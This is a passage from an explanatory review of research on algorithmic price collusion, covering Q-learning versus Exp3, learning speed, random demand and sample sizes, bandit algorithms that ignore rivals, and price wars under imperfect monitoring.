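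A high average price does not guarantee a good profit either. When den Boer and colleagues extended the original price list equally at both ends, to run from 1.02 to 2.38, the average price stayed at 1.70 but profit fell to 14 percent below the competitive level. The short-run gains in the 2020 experiment therefore came from the choice of list. The researchers in that experiment built the list from the competitive and monopoly prices, which they calculated from the demand formula. A firm that still has to learn its demand could not calculate those prices, and it would have no obvious reason to rule out most prices below the competitive one unless it already meant to keep prices high.

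Most simulations leave out the profit lost during learning. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) says that judging an algorithm by its final behaviour turns exploration into a "costless pre-game". If the algorithm learns while it is selling, the firm loses profit each time it tries a bad price.

### Q-learning against a simpler rule

A firm could also choose different software. Den Boer and colleagues tested this by matching Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Exp3 has no memory of the rival's prices and does not plan ahead. It keeps one running score for each price and works as follows:

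1. It draws a price at random, with higher probabilities for prices with higher scores.
2. It observes the profit and updates the scores, making a larger correction when the price it drew had a low probability. This compensates for how seldom it tries such prices.
3. It recalculates the probabilities, which rise exponentially with the scores.

Exp3 has a proven limit on how far its expected profit can fall below what the best single fixed price would have earned, whatever the rival does. This limit shrinks relative to total profit as the discount factor approaches 1. Q-learning has no comparable guarantee against a rival who is also learning.

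The contest used the standard test market and the original price list. Each score is a profit gain, calculated here from a firm's discounted profit over the effective time horizon.

| Discount factor | Horizon (periods) | Q-learning against Q-learning | Exp3 against Q-learning | Q-learning against Exp3 | Exp3 against Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 165 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 842 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
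| 0.999 | 8,449 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.9999 | 84,516 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

At 0.95 the horizon is too short for either method to learn anything, so all the scores are close to the 0.50 that random pricing earns on this list. If both firms use Q-learning at 0.9999, each scores 0.49. If one switches to Exp3, its score rises to 0.62 and its rival's falls to 0.26. The rival would then do better to switch too, which would leave both with 0.37, so the choice of method is itself a prisoner's dilemma in which Q-learning is the cooperative option.

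On the centred price list, Exp3 is again the better choice at 0.9999, but the dilemma disappears. Two Q-learning firms score −0.42 each, so they earn less than the competitive profit. If one firm switches to Exp3, its own score rises to −0.21 and its rival's to −0.30. If both switch, each scores −0.06. Random pricing on this list is so unprofitable that both firms gain when either gives it up.

In their published article, den Boer and colleagues argue from such results that Q-learning firms would have to commit to the same algorithm, settings, price lists and starting time. They think this much synchronisation points towards an explicit cartel agreement, which competition law already forbids.

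The contest mostly shows the weakness of a Q-learning algorithm that is still exploring. Over the 84,516 periods, about 85 percent of its prices are random, and Exp3 profits by learning the best reply to them. Den Boer and colleagues did not test a discount factor high enough for exploration to end within the horizon, so we cannot tell from the scores how Exp3 would fare against an algorithm that had finished learning. Frick assumes that the firms have already chosen their learning algorithms, which he considers reasonable if the firms are patient or the algorithms learn fast enough. But in the range that den Boer and colleagues tested, Q-learning's disadvantage grows with the discount factor, so patience alone does not help.

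### When firms prefer slow algorithms

Exp3 won by learning faster, but *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) proves that firms do not always want the fastest algorithm available. In the model, two firms each choose between a high and a low price, and their profits form a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm's algorithm sets a probability of charging the high price and continuously adjusts it in whichever direction raises current profit. Such algorithms cannot punish a rival, and they always end at the low price. The firms choose only how fast their algorithms adjust, and they aim to maximize discounted profit over the whole path.

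The outcome depends on whether a firm gains more from cutting its price when its rival charges the high price or the low price. If the gain is at least as large when the rival charges the high price, each firm always wants to learn faster. There is then no equilibrium unless learning speed has an upper limit, in which case both firms learn at that limit.

In the opposite case, learning faster can reduce a firm's profit. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues give an example in which each firm earns 8 when both prices are high and −1 when both are low. A firm that undercuts earns 9, and the firm it undercuts earns −3. Cutting the price gains 1 against a rival at the high price and 2 against a rival at the low price. As one firm's algorithm moves towards the low price, the other gains more from a cut and moves faster too, which ends the profitable period of high prices sooner. If both algorithms begin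 with a 90 percent probability of the high price, the best speed against a rival with a speed of 1 is about 0.91, and when both firms choose their speeds, they settle on about 0.48 each.

More generally, they prove that if a firm loses enough when its rival switches to the low price, both firms choose a limited speed from some starting points. That speed is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms choose slower algorithms.

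The two-price version of the test market has the right kind of profits for this effect, since cutting the price gains 0.105 when the rival charges the low price and only 0.030 when it charges the high price. But the effect is probably too weak there. The loss from the rival's switch is 0.145, or 1.38 times the 0.105 gain, and the equation that Askenazi-Golan and colleagues derive requires a ratio of at least 1.83.

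Their result still implies that slow learning can harm customers, even if the algorithms never learn to collude. If prices start high, for example because a cartel or a shortage has just ended, customers overpay during the years the algorithms take to find the competitive price.

### Earlier price rises, faster markets and average profit

Defenders of the 2020 findings have several replies to the objection about time. One is that prices begin to rise long before convergence. In the two-price market, most of the collusive pairs formed between periods 12,308 and 40,000. That is 1.4 to 4.6 years at one price an hour, or 9 to 28 days at one a minute. Convergence times therefore overstate the wait for higher prices, perhaps by a lot. But these pairs had a discount factor of 0.95, which gives almost no weight to profits even 12,308 periods away. Collusion became rarer at discount factors high enough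 to give those profits meaningful weight.

Financial markets are a stronger reply to the objection that learning must take decades, because prices and trades there can follow each other many times a second. At one price a second, 850,000 periods take about ten days, and discounting at any normal interest rate hardly matters. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed speculators who traded by reinforcement learning, and found that they could sustain collusive profits without agreement or communication. Their model covers trading on private information, so it does not show that the logit sellers in the test market would behave the same way at high speed. Calvano and colleagues add that traders usually have less market power than sellers of goods, but that even a small effect on prices could bring them large profits.

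Frick's algorithms maximise average profit per period over an unlimited future, so they don't need a discount factor. This avoids the choice between a factor that implies absurd discounting over a year and one too close to 1 for Q-learning to handle. However, the average gives zero weight to any finite learning phase, because it divides that phase's profits by a number of periods that grows without limit. By this measure, an algorithm that loses money for a century and then colludes forever is as good as one that colludes from the first day. The firm's owners still lose profit while the algorithm learns, so the calendar time has to be short. At one price an hour, even Frick's 50,000 periods would take almost six years.

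## How random demand blurs the profit from each price

Most simulations give the algorithm the exact profit that a price earns on average. When both sellers in the standard test market charge 1.9250, each sells to exactly 36.5 percent of customers every period. In a real shop, some number of shoppers turn up and each either buys or doesn't. One period's profit depends partly on luck, so a seller has to charge a price to many shoppers before it knows what that price earns on average.

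### How many shoppers it takes to see a gain

Suppose one seller always charges the monopoly price of 1.9250, and the other tests whether cutting its price from 1.9250 to the competitive price of 1.4729 would raise its profit. Each shopper earns the second seller either its full margin or nothing, so the variance of its profit per shopper is the margin squared times q(1 − q), where q is the probability of a sale.

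| | Price 1.9250 | Price 1.4729 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on a sale | 0.9250 | 0.4729 |
| Probability that a shopper buys | 0.3649 | 0.7780 |
| Expected profit per shopper | 0.3375 | 0.3679 |
| Variance of profit per shopper | 0.1983 | 0.0386 |

The cut raises expected profit by 0.0304 per shopper. The usual sample-size formula gives the number of shoppers the seller needs at each price to detect this:

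n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1983 + 0.0386) / 0.0304² ≈ 2,000

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, at which the test reports a difference one time in twenty when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. Select Statistics, whose online calculator uses the formula, states it for two groups with equal variances. The variances differ here, so their sum replaces twice the common variance.

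The seller therefore needs about 4,000 shoppers in total, and the rival must keep its price fixed throughout. This assumes the seller can count the shoppers who leave without buying. If it sees only its sales, and shoppers arrive at random, it cannot tell whether low sales come from a bad price or from few shoppers, and the number of shoppers needed at each price rises to about 4,100.

Bigger gains take fewer shoppers to detect. A cut to 1.66, close to the best reply, raises profit by 0.074 per shopper, and a seller needs only about 430 shoppers at each price to detect that gain. But the seller would first have to find 1.66 among the 15 prices in the 2020 experiment. Telling it from the neighbouring price, 1.70, takes about 590,000 shoppers at each, although a seller that confused the two would lose less than half a percent of its profit.

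### How noise enters the Q-learning update

Q-learning does not run a test of this kind. Each time it charges a price, it moves one estimate a fraction α of the way towards the latest result, and part of that result is luck. Let σ² be the variance of the luck in one period's profit. If luck in different periods is independent, each update changes the variance V of the estimate as follows:

new V = (1 − α)² × old V + α² × σ²

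The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds a fresh one. V stops changing when the two effects balance, which happens at

V = α² × σ² / (1 − (1 − α)²) = σ² × α / (2 − α)

Engineers use the same formula in quality control, where they track a weighted average of measurements from a production line, and Montana State University derives it for that purpose. When α is 0.15, the factor α/(2 − α) is 0.081, so the estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 12 results. This is true even after thousands of results, because each new one reduces the weight on the older ones.

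With one shopper per period, the standard deviation of the profit at 1.9250 is √0.1983, or 0.445. The estimate for that price therefore has a typical error of √0.081 × 0.445, or 0.127, about four times the gap of 0.0304 that the algorithm needs to detect. Combined with the error in the estimate for the lower price, this gives the estimated difference a typical error of 0.139, large enough for the algorithm to rank the two prices wrongly about 41 percent of the time.

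Noise also obscures the loss that deters price cuts. Against a rival that plays Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, the punishment turns the gain from a single cut into a net loss of 0.078, slightly more than half the error of 0.139 that comes from the current profit alone. The update also adds the highest estimate in the next state's row, which tends to be too high because it is the maximum of several noisy estimates.

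More training does not remove the error. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves that with a constant learning rate α, the estimates settle into a probability distribution instead of a single value, and it bounds the variance of that distribution. An algorithm could shrink α over time so that each estimate became a plain average of all its observations, but then profits from the early periods, when the rival was still setting prices at random, would count as much as recent ones.

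### Shorter periods mean fewer sales

A firm can reduce the error by lowering α or by collecting more sales before each update. With one shopper per period, α would have to fall to about 0.001 to match the precision of the 2,000-shopper test. A cell's arbitrary starting value would then take almost 700 visits to lose half its weight, compared with about four visits when α is 0.15.

A shop can instead keep α at 0.15 and make each period long enough for about 163 shoppers, because 12.3 results from 163 shoppers each contain as much information as 2,000 shoppers. Longer periods also delay learning, because the algorithm still needs hundreds of thousands of them. The table compares the two options for a shop with 1,000 shoppers a day.

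| One price every | Shoppers per period | Error in the estimated difference, as a multiple of the 0.0304 gap | Time for 850,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,000 | 0.14 | 2,327 years |
| Hour | 42 | 0.7 | 97 years |
| Minute | 0.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 years |

Changing prices every minute shortens the learning time to something a firm might accept, but most periods then have at most one shopper. With 163 shoppers per period, 850,000 periods require 139 million shoppers, which would take this shop 380 years to get. To finish within a year, it would need 380,000 shoppers a day for a single product.

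These figures set a demanding standard, because an algorithm might learn to keep prices high without ranking every pair of prices so reliably. Only simulations with random demand can show how much noise an algorithm tolerates.

### Q-learning with random demand

Calvano and colleagues ran such a simulation as a check on their main results. They replaced the 1 in the logit formula, which stands for buying nothing, with exp(a₀/μ) and drew a₀ in every period from three equally likely values, −0.15, 0 and 0.15. The algorithms set their prices without knowing a₀, but they still saw both prices from the previous period exactly. The average profit gain fell from 85 to 80 percent, and to 70 percent when the researchers widened the range to ±0.25.

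The wider range varies demand substantially. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, each sells to between 25 and 44 percent of customers, depending on the draw. The standard deviation of a seller's profit is 0.073, which is what chance alone would produce with about 38 shoppers per period. The narrower range corresponds to about 100 shoppers. With one shopper per period, the variance would be 38 times that of the wider range, and the 2020 experiment does not show what the algorithms would learn with that much noise.

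Sellers that observe a demand shock before setting prices have an easier task because they can adjust for it. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning sellers with this information still colluded. They could learn to charge less when demand was high, which is when a rival gains most from undercutting, but only if both sellers observed the shocks.

### Algorithms that ignore their rivals

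Noise can have a much larger effect on algorithms that pay no attention to rivals' prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied two sellers who each price as if they were alone in the market. Firms have practical reasons to do this, because it leaves them only one price to experiment with. A seller's demand is

d = 0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

Costs are zero, the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Each seller chooses from 91 prices between 0.10 and 1.00 and sees only its own profit, with a random error added.

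Both sellers use an upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. This is a standard solution to the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. In its basic form, the algorithm gives every price a score:

score = average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has charged that price. The algorithm always charges the price with the highest score. A price can score well because it has earned a lot or because it has seldom been tried, so the algorithm explores without drawing prices at random. Hansen and colleagues mainly used a refined version that also accounts for how much each price's profit has varied.

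Hansen and colleagues drew the random error uniformly between −1/δ and 1/δ, and varied δ, their signal-to-noise ratio, from 0.1 to 10. If demand is the probability that one shopper buys, then at the monopoly price the noise at δ = 10 matches the random variation in the share of shoppers who buy when about 35 arrive per period. The noise at δ = 0.1 matches the variation with only one shopper every almost 300 periods. They ran each simulation for two million periods and treated the last 1,000 as the long run.

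When the noise was large, the two sellers ended at prices statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price of 0.40. As the noise shrank, their prices rose until they were indistinguishable from the monopoly price of 0.80. A single firm selling both products found 0.80 at every level of noise. The pattern also held with logit demand and with another algorithm of the same type.

### Why correlated experiments raise prices

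In the simulations with little noise, the two sellers' prices moved together. When a seller raised its price, its rival happened to raise its price too, so fewer customers left. A seller that ignores its rival therefore underestimates how many sales it loses by raising its own price, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. In the market above, a seller that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.09 in sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 0.03 if the rival's price rises by the same amount. A seller that attributes the smaller loss to its own price alone estimates its demand as 0.48 − 0.3 × own price, and the best price for that demand is exactly 0.80.

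The two-price version of the standard test market shows how much correlation this takes. Suppose the rival's price matches the seller's own with probability c, whichever price the seller charges. The seller then observes these average profits:

high price: 0.1180 + 0.2195 × c

low price: 0.3679 − 0.1450 × c

If the two sellers experiment independently and try both prices equally often, c is one half and the low price looks better, at 0.295 against 0.228. If they always match, the high price looks better, at 0.3375 against 0.2229. The two prices look equally good when c is about 0.69.

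Hansen and colleagues proved that such matching arises by itself when there are two prices and no noise. UCB tries each price once in the first two periods. Whether the sellers try them in the same order or in opposite orders, both have the same record after period 2. Because their algorithms are also identical, they choose the same price in period 3, earn the same profit, and keep matching in every later period. After period 2, they therefore observe only the profits earned when both charge the high price or both charge the low one. The high price earns them more, so the share of periods in which they charge the low one shrinks to zero.

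Demand noise breaks the symmetry between the two sellers because random demand affects each differently, so their records differ and they try prices at different times. Both learn that the low price earns more whatever the rival does. Afterwards they are unlikely to return to the high price in the same period, and a seller that tries it alone earns little. The analysis leaves open how much noise this takes.

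Two further simulations by Hansen and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, both sellers used an algorithm that draws a random price 1 percent of the time, which makes their experiments independent, and prices were competitive at every level of noise. In the second, one seller used UCB and the other matched its price instantly, and prices were at the monopoly level even with the largest noise. Noise therefore matters in this market mainly because it determines whether the sellers' prices move together.

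*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) extended the proof to a large class of algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma, without demand noise. Two copies of any bandit algorithm that makes no random choices always end at the high price. Algorithms that keep exploring at random never do so in the long run. If random exploration fades, either outcome is possible. For slow fading, the paper gives a rule of thumb based on how much more a seller earns than when it is undercut. High prices are likely if this gain when both prices are low is less than a quarter of the gain when both are high. In the two-price test market the ratio is 48 percent, so the rule predicts competitive prices.

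The two UCB sellers can end at the high price even when they are not exactly symmetric. When Douglas and colleagues gave them different exploration settings, 41 percent of 73,000 simulated pairs ended there. When one seller started up to 99 periods before the other, 38 percent did.

Real sellers might move their prices together for practical reasons, even if noise gives them different records. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, note that Amazon limits how often software can query and change prices, which encourages sellers to update in batches at regular times. They also note that many sellers use the same repricing services, some of which reset prices at night, and that many prices change at once during sales events such as Black Friday. In Light and Wang's model, demand is noisy and sellers test small price changes around their current price.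 Prices settle above the competitive level if sellers cannot see each other's prices and their tests are positively correlated. They settle at the competitive level if the tests are independent or every seller sees all prices.

Irregular timing should then make high prices less likely. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that random timing of price updates can weaken collusion between Q-learning algorithms.

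Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in Amazon prices that other researchers had collected every 25 minutes in 2014 and 2015. They compared the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 products, using the variation in new customer reviews as a stand-in for demand noise. The two sellers' prices were almost uncorrelated for many products and moved almost in lockstep for many others. In the quarter of products with the steadiest demand, the top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers than they did for the remaining products. Their prices also seemed more closely correlated, but that difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence for the mechanism because Hansen and colleagues did not know the sellers' costs or whether they used such algorithms.

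### When experiments fade too soon

High prices in these models come from a mistake about demand, which raises the question of why a firm would not correct it. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, address this in a market with noisy demand. With two identical sellers, a seller's demand is

d = A − B × own price + C × rival's price + noise

The noise is independent across sellers and periods. In each period, a seller fits a linear equation to its past data, calculates the price that would maximise its revenue next period, and adds a small random amount to that price as an experiment. An "informed" seller includes the rival's price in the equation, while an "oblivious" seller leaves it out.

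An oblivious seller needs enough variation in its own price, or the luck in its early sales will distort its estimates permanently. Wu and Zeevi show that a modest amount of experimentation is enough to remove this error, even if the experiments become smaller over time. A second error remains. The slope that an oblivious seller estimates tends towards −B + C × r, where r measures how far the rival's price has moved with its own. If r is the same for both sellers, they end at the price

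A / (2B − C − C × r)

In one of Wu and Zeevi's examples, A is 2.5, B is 1 and C is 0.4. The end price is then 1.25 if r is −1, 1.56 (the competitive price) if r is 0, 1.79 if r is 0.5, and 2.08 (the monopoly price) if r is 1.

The demand equation does not determine r, which depends on the prices the two sellers happen to have charged. If the sellers experiment less and less over time, chance movements early on can leave a lasting correlation. Wu and Zeevi prove that each seller's average price still converges, but to a level that differs from run to run. Of three simulations with the same settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between. When both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level.

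Learning itself can make prices move together, even if the sellers' initial experiments are independent. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) let oblivious sellers draw random prices for a while and then stop experimenting. If both start with prices well below the competitive level, both find that they should charge more, and their prices rise together. Each loses fewer sales than it would by raising prices alone, so it continues to raise its price. In the limit of very small initial experiments and a long horizon, sellers who start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price end exactly at the monopoly price, while those who start in between stay where they are. Independent noise in demand does not prevent this, because the sellers have stopped the experiments that would correct their estimates.

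### Why a seller gains by using rivals' prices

Wu and Zeevi argue that these high prices are unlikely to last among firms that choose their methods well. If one of two oblivious sellers varies its price much more than the other, it learns the true slope, because its own experiments are much larger than any movement the two prices share. It can then set a price close to the best reply to its rival's average price, while the rival generally keeps losing revenue because its estimate is wrong. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the other. They expect this to escalate until both sellers experiment at a constant rate forever.

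Constant experiments bring prices to the competitive level on average. The proof requires the experiments to be strong relative to the effect of rivals' prices, but prices also converged in all 18 simulated markets that violated this condition. The experiments continually reduce revenue, because each random departure from the best price loses some. The expected loss per period is B times the variance of the experiments.

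An informed seller avoids this problem. It can separate the effect of the rival's price from that of its own, so it learns the true demand equation and can experiment less over time. It also needs to forecast the rival's next price to choose its own, and it uses the rival's average price so far as the forecast. The table shows long-run profit gains in a simulated market with two sellers and 60,000 periods.

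| Sellers | Variance of the oblivious sellers' experiments | Profit gain of seller 1 | Profit gain of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both oblivious | 0.20 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Both oblivious | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Seller 1 oblivious, seller 2 informed | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Both informed | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing to be informed is the dominant choice, because a seller does better that way whatever the other seller does. If both sellers choose it, prices are competitive and neither loses profit to permanent experiments.

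The argument is weaker when two oblivious sellers both let their experiments fade, because they often end above the competitive price and would earn more than two informed sellers. Wu and Zeevi rule this case out because either seller could gain by experimenting more, but their game does not include the choice of how much to experiment. The advantage of being informed can also be small. With a variance of 0.05, two oblivious sellers lose only 4 percent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, and collecting rivals' prices might cost a firm more than that.

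The result also depends on how well the informed seller can predict its rival. When Wu and Zeevi gave it the oblivious seller's exact next price, its profit gain rose to 0.31 and prices settled above the competitive level. The informed seller then responded to every experiment within the same period, so the oblivious seller again saw the two prices move together. Wu and Zeevi regard perfect prediction as an upper limit, since no seller can foresee a random experiment. But software that reacts to a new price within seconds would come close to that limit if customers respond much more slowly.

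The sellers in this model aim only at the next period's revenue, so they have no reason to punish a price cut. Seeing rivals' prices lets them correct a mistake that would otherwise keep prices high. The Q-learning algorithms in the 2020 experiment, by contrast, needed that information to punish price cuts.

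## How random demand hides a rival's price cut

A seller can punish a rival's price cut only if it knows about the cut. The algorithms in the 2020 experiment saw both sellers' prices from the previous period exactly, as sellers on Amazon can. When firms give private discounts or trade anonymously, a seller can detect a rival's cut only through its own results, which weak demand can also worsen.

Suppose both sellers in the standard test market charge the monopoly price of 1.9250, so each sells to 36 percent of shoppers. If one seller's share then falls to 25 percent, its rival may have cut its price to 1.72, or demand may have taken the lowest value in the wider range that Calvano and colleagues tested. Random variation among individual shoppers is a smaller problem. If the rival cuts its price to 1.66, the other seller's share falls so sharply that it can detect the drop after about 75 shoppers,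 far fewer than a seller needs to learn whether such a cut would be profitable. But however many shoppers it observes, the seller cannot tell a rival's price cut from a market-wide slump, a problem economists call imperfect monitoring.

### Why price wars follow bad luck

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published the classic model of collusion under imperfect monitoring in 1984. Firms choose how much to produce, and the market then determines the price. Each firm sees the price but not the other firms' output. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, adapted the model for two Q-learning algorithms with no production costs and this price formula:

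price = d − q₁ − q₂

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs, and d is the strength of demand, which varies at random around 300. At average demand, each firm produces 100 in the competitive outcome, the price is 100, and each earns 10,000. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 75, which raises the price to 150 and each firm's profit to 11,250. Producing more is equivalent to a price cut in this model. If one firm produces 100 while the other stays at 75, the price falls to 125, and the firm that expanded earns 12,500 while the other earns 9,375.

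In Green and Porter's model, firms use a trigger price to deter each other from raising output. They keep output low while the market price stays above the trigger. If the price falls below it, they produce the competitive amount for a fixed number of periods and then return to the low output. This price war has to be temporary, because otherwise the first slump in demand that pushed the price below the trigger would end collusion for good.

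If the threat of a price war works, no firm raises its output above the collusive level, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still have to fight, because if they ignored low prices, each could raise its output and blame weak demand for the low price.

Price wars reduce profits more when the price is a weaker sign of whether a firm has expanded. Suppose bad luck alone pushes the price below the trigger in 10 percent of periods, and the discount factor is 0.95. If a firm's expansion to 100 raises that chance to 60 percent, three-period wars are enough to deter it, and they take up 23 percent of the time. If expansion raises the chance only to 30 percent, each war has to last 15 periods, and wars take up 60 percent of the time. The long-run profit gain falls from 77 to 40 percent.

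### Two algorithms that see only the market price

In the main test by Calzolari and colleagues, demand is 290 or 310 with equal probability, independently in each period. Each algorithm chooses among 15 outputs, from 70 to 105 in steps of 2.5, before observing demand. The market price can therefore take 37 values, from 80 to 170. The algorithm's state is only last period's price, so its table has 37 × 15 = 555 cells. If the state were both firms' outputs from last period, the table would have 3,375 cells. The learning rate, exploration and discount factor are the same as in the main setting of the 2020 experiment.

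A switch between the two demand levels moves the price by exactly as much as eight steps in the rival's output, so a demand shock and a change in the rival's output can produce the same price. For any output it chooses, a firm can face 23 different prices, and seven of them fit two different outputs by its rival. If a firm that produces 75 sees a price of 140, its rival may have produced 75 under weak demand or 95 under strong demand.

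Calzolari and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, using the convergence test from the 2020 experiment. To separate the effect of poor monitoring from the effect of random demand itself, they also simulated algorithms that saw both outputs, and markets with steady demand. They then tried five demand levels from 250 to 350 and 27 output levels from 60 to 125. The table gives the average profit gains in percent.

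| What the algorithms see | Steady demand | Two demand levels | Five demand levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' outputs | 84.2 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Market price only | 89.6 | 76.3 | 71.9 |

With steady demand, the algorithms that saw only the price earned more, despite having less information. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that their smaller table lets them explore each cell more and makes coordination simpler. Random demand reduced their earnings by 13.4 points, compared with 4.4 points for the algorithms that saw both outputs. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference, 8.9 points, to imperfect monitoring. The same calculation for five demand levels gives almost 18 points, but this figure is rougher because it uses steady-demand results for 15 outputs.

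A profit gain of 76 percent makes collusion look more complete than it was. If both firms always produced the same amount, they would earn this profit by producing about 87 units each, at an average price of about 126, which is only halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Profit changes little near its maximum, so the firms get most of the extra profit from the first half of the price increase toward the monopoly level.

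The test with two demand levels is also much easier than Green and Porter's problem. If both firms normally produce 75, the price is always 140 or 160. A rival can hide an expansion only by producing exactly 95 when demand happens to be strong. Any other expansion leads to a different price, which reveals it. In principle, the firms could therefore produce 75 each, punish only prices below 140 and never start a price war by accident. At a discount factor of 0.95, this punishment would deter every expansion.

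The test is harder with five demand levels, because a rival that moves from 75 to 100 then pushes the price outside its normal range only when demand is at its lowest, in one period out of five. The algorithms still kept 72 percent of the possible profit gain, which is better evidence that they can cope with imperfect monitoring.

### Price wars with a one-period memory

Green and Porter's firms have to remember when a price war began. An algorithm that remembers only last period's price cannot do this. If it produced the competitive amount after every price below a trigger, that output would keep the price below the trigger, and the war would never end.

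The algorithms' average strategy avoids this problem. The lower last period's price was, the more they produce, but the increase is small enough that the price starts to recover at once. Suppose each extra unit lowers the price by 1, and each of two firms produces 3 extra units for every 10 by which last period's price fell short of its usual level. After a shock lowers the price by 10, both firms add 3 units, so the next price is 6 too low. They then add 1.8 units each, and the following price is 3.6 too low. The firms don't need to remember when the price war began, because they respond only to the size of the last shortfall. The war fades as long as each firm's extra output is less than half the shortfall.

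With five demand levels, the average strategy came closer to a trigger-price strategy. Output was nearly the same after any of the higher prices and rose only after low ones, so mild slumps in demand no longer led to price wars.

After learning had ended, Calzolari and colleagues also held demand fixed and forced one algorithm to raise its output for one period. The other algorithm responded by raising its own output, and both then gradually returned to their earlier levels. The response was stronger when demand was weak, because the extra output then pushed the price below any level that a demand shock alone could produce.

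This evidence for a reward-punishment scheme has two weaknesses. First, the smooth strategy is an average over 1,000 sessions, and individual pairs learned very different strategies. An average of many abrupt responses at different prices would also look smooth. Second, Calzolari and colleagues do not report whether the forced expansion reduced the profit of the firm that made it.

The return to earlier outputs proves little by itself. In the standard price-setting market, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that 914 of their 1,024 pairs ended up in the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so their prices would have recovered after any disturbance. The researchers also paired the trained algorithms with a scripted rival that kept its price high until undercut and then punished forever. The algorithms undercut it anyway and incurred the permanent punishment.

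A longer memory did not raise profits, although it should make a price war easier to time. With two periods of memory, the profit gain was 75.7 percent, about the same as before, and with three it fell to 64.5 percent. Calzolari and colleagues suspect that the larger table made learning harder, and learning did take longer. The algorithms did better when demand changed slowly, and the profit gain rose to 86.7 percent when the correlation between one period's demand and the next was 0.9. If demand switches between two levels with this correlation, it stays at each for 20 periods on average, so the market is almost as predictable as one with steady demand.

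### When both sellers can see demand

Sellers who know the state of demand can avoid mistaking a slump for a rival's price cut. In Zexin Ye's *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, a third party tells two Q-learning sellers the current level of demand before they set their prices. A real example of such a third party is the American company RealPage, which uses landlords' private data to estimate demand and recommend rents. Ye's sellers offer identical products, so the cheaper one gets all the customers. They also see each other's past prices.

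When sellers know demand, they face a different problem, which Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner analysed in 1986. They are more tempted to undercut each other in a boom. Suppose customers buy 12 − m units in a boom and 8 − m in a slump, where m is the sellers' margin over cost, and booms and slumps are equally likely. The monopoly margin is 6 in a boom and 4 in a slump, and each of the two sellers earns 18 in a boom and 8 in a slump. A seller that slightly undercuts its rival doubles its profit, so it gains 18 in a boom and 8 in a slump. If the rival then sells at cost forever, the seller loses an average of 13 in each later period, whether it undercut in a boom or a slump.

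With a discount factor above 0.58, the future loss from undercutting outweighs the immediate gain, even in a boom. The sellers can therefore always charge the monopoly price, which rises and falls with demand. At 0.55, the gain from undercutting the monopoly price in a boom exceeds the future loss. The highest margin the sellers can sustain in a boom is then 2.7, compared with 4 in a slump, so prices are lower in booms than in slumps.

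Ye's algorithms learned both patterns. At medium discount factors, they charged less in booms than in slumps. At high discount factors, prices rose and fell with demand if the algorithms stored past demand as well as past prices. If they stored only past prices, they mostly charged one constant price above the competitive level. A constant price makes monitoring easy because any lower price must be a cut. If prices varied with demand, an algorithm without a record of last period's demand could not distinguish a normal slump price from a cut.

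For the constant prices, Ye tested every possible one-period undercut at every level of demand, and the expected loss always exceeded the expected gain. This is a more thorough check than a single forced deviation. However, Ye's algorithms had an advantage that a new seller would lack, because they were given the probability of each level of demand from the start.

When only one seller saw demand, the other treated its lower prices during booms as cheating, and the resulting price wars spread to slumps. When both saw demand, they still earned profits above the competitive level, but smaller ones than when neither saw it. Hiding demand information from algorithms may therefore fail to lower prices. In this market, hiding it would have raised the sellers' profits at their customers' expense, because the sellers could still see each other's prices.

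### Monitoring rivals in a securities market

Trading in financial markets is anonymous and very noisy. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, two speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period and decide how much of it to order. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of their orders and random orders from "noise traders". A third group of investors ignores news about the asset's value and buys more when the price is low.

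Each speculator's profit is the size of its order multiplied by the difference between the asset's value and price. Large orders move the price towards the asset's value, which reduces the profit on every unit. The speculators therefore collude by ordering less than they would in competition.

In the main version with many price-sensitive investors, each unit ordered moves the price by about 0.002. If the asset is worth 1 more than average, each speculator orders about 167 units in competition and 125 in a perfect cartel. When both order 125, the price rises by 0.50. If one orders 167 instead, the price rises by 0.58 and that speculator's profit increases by 11 percent.

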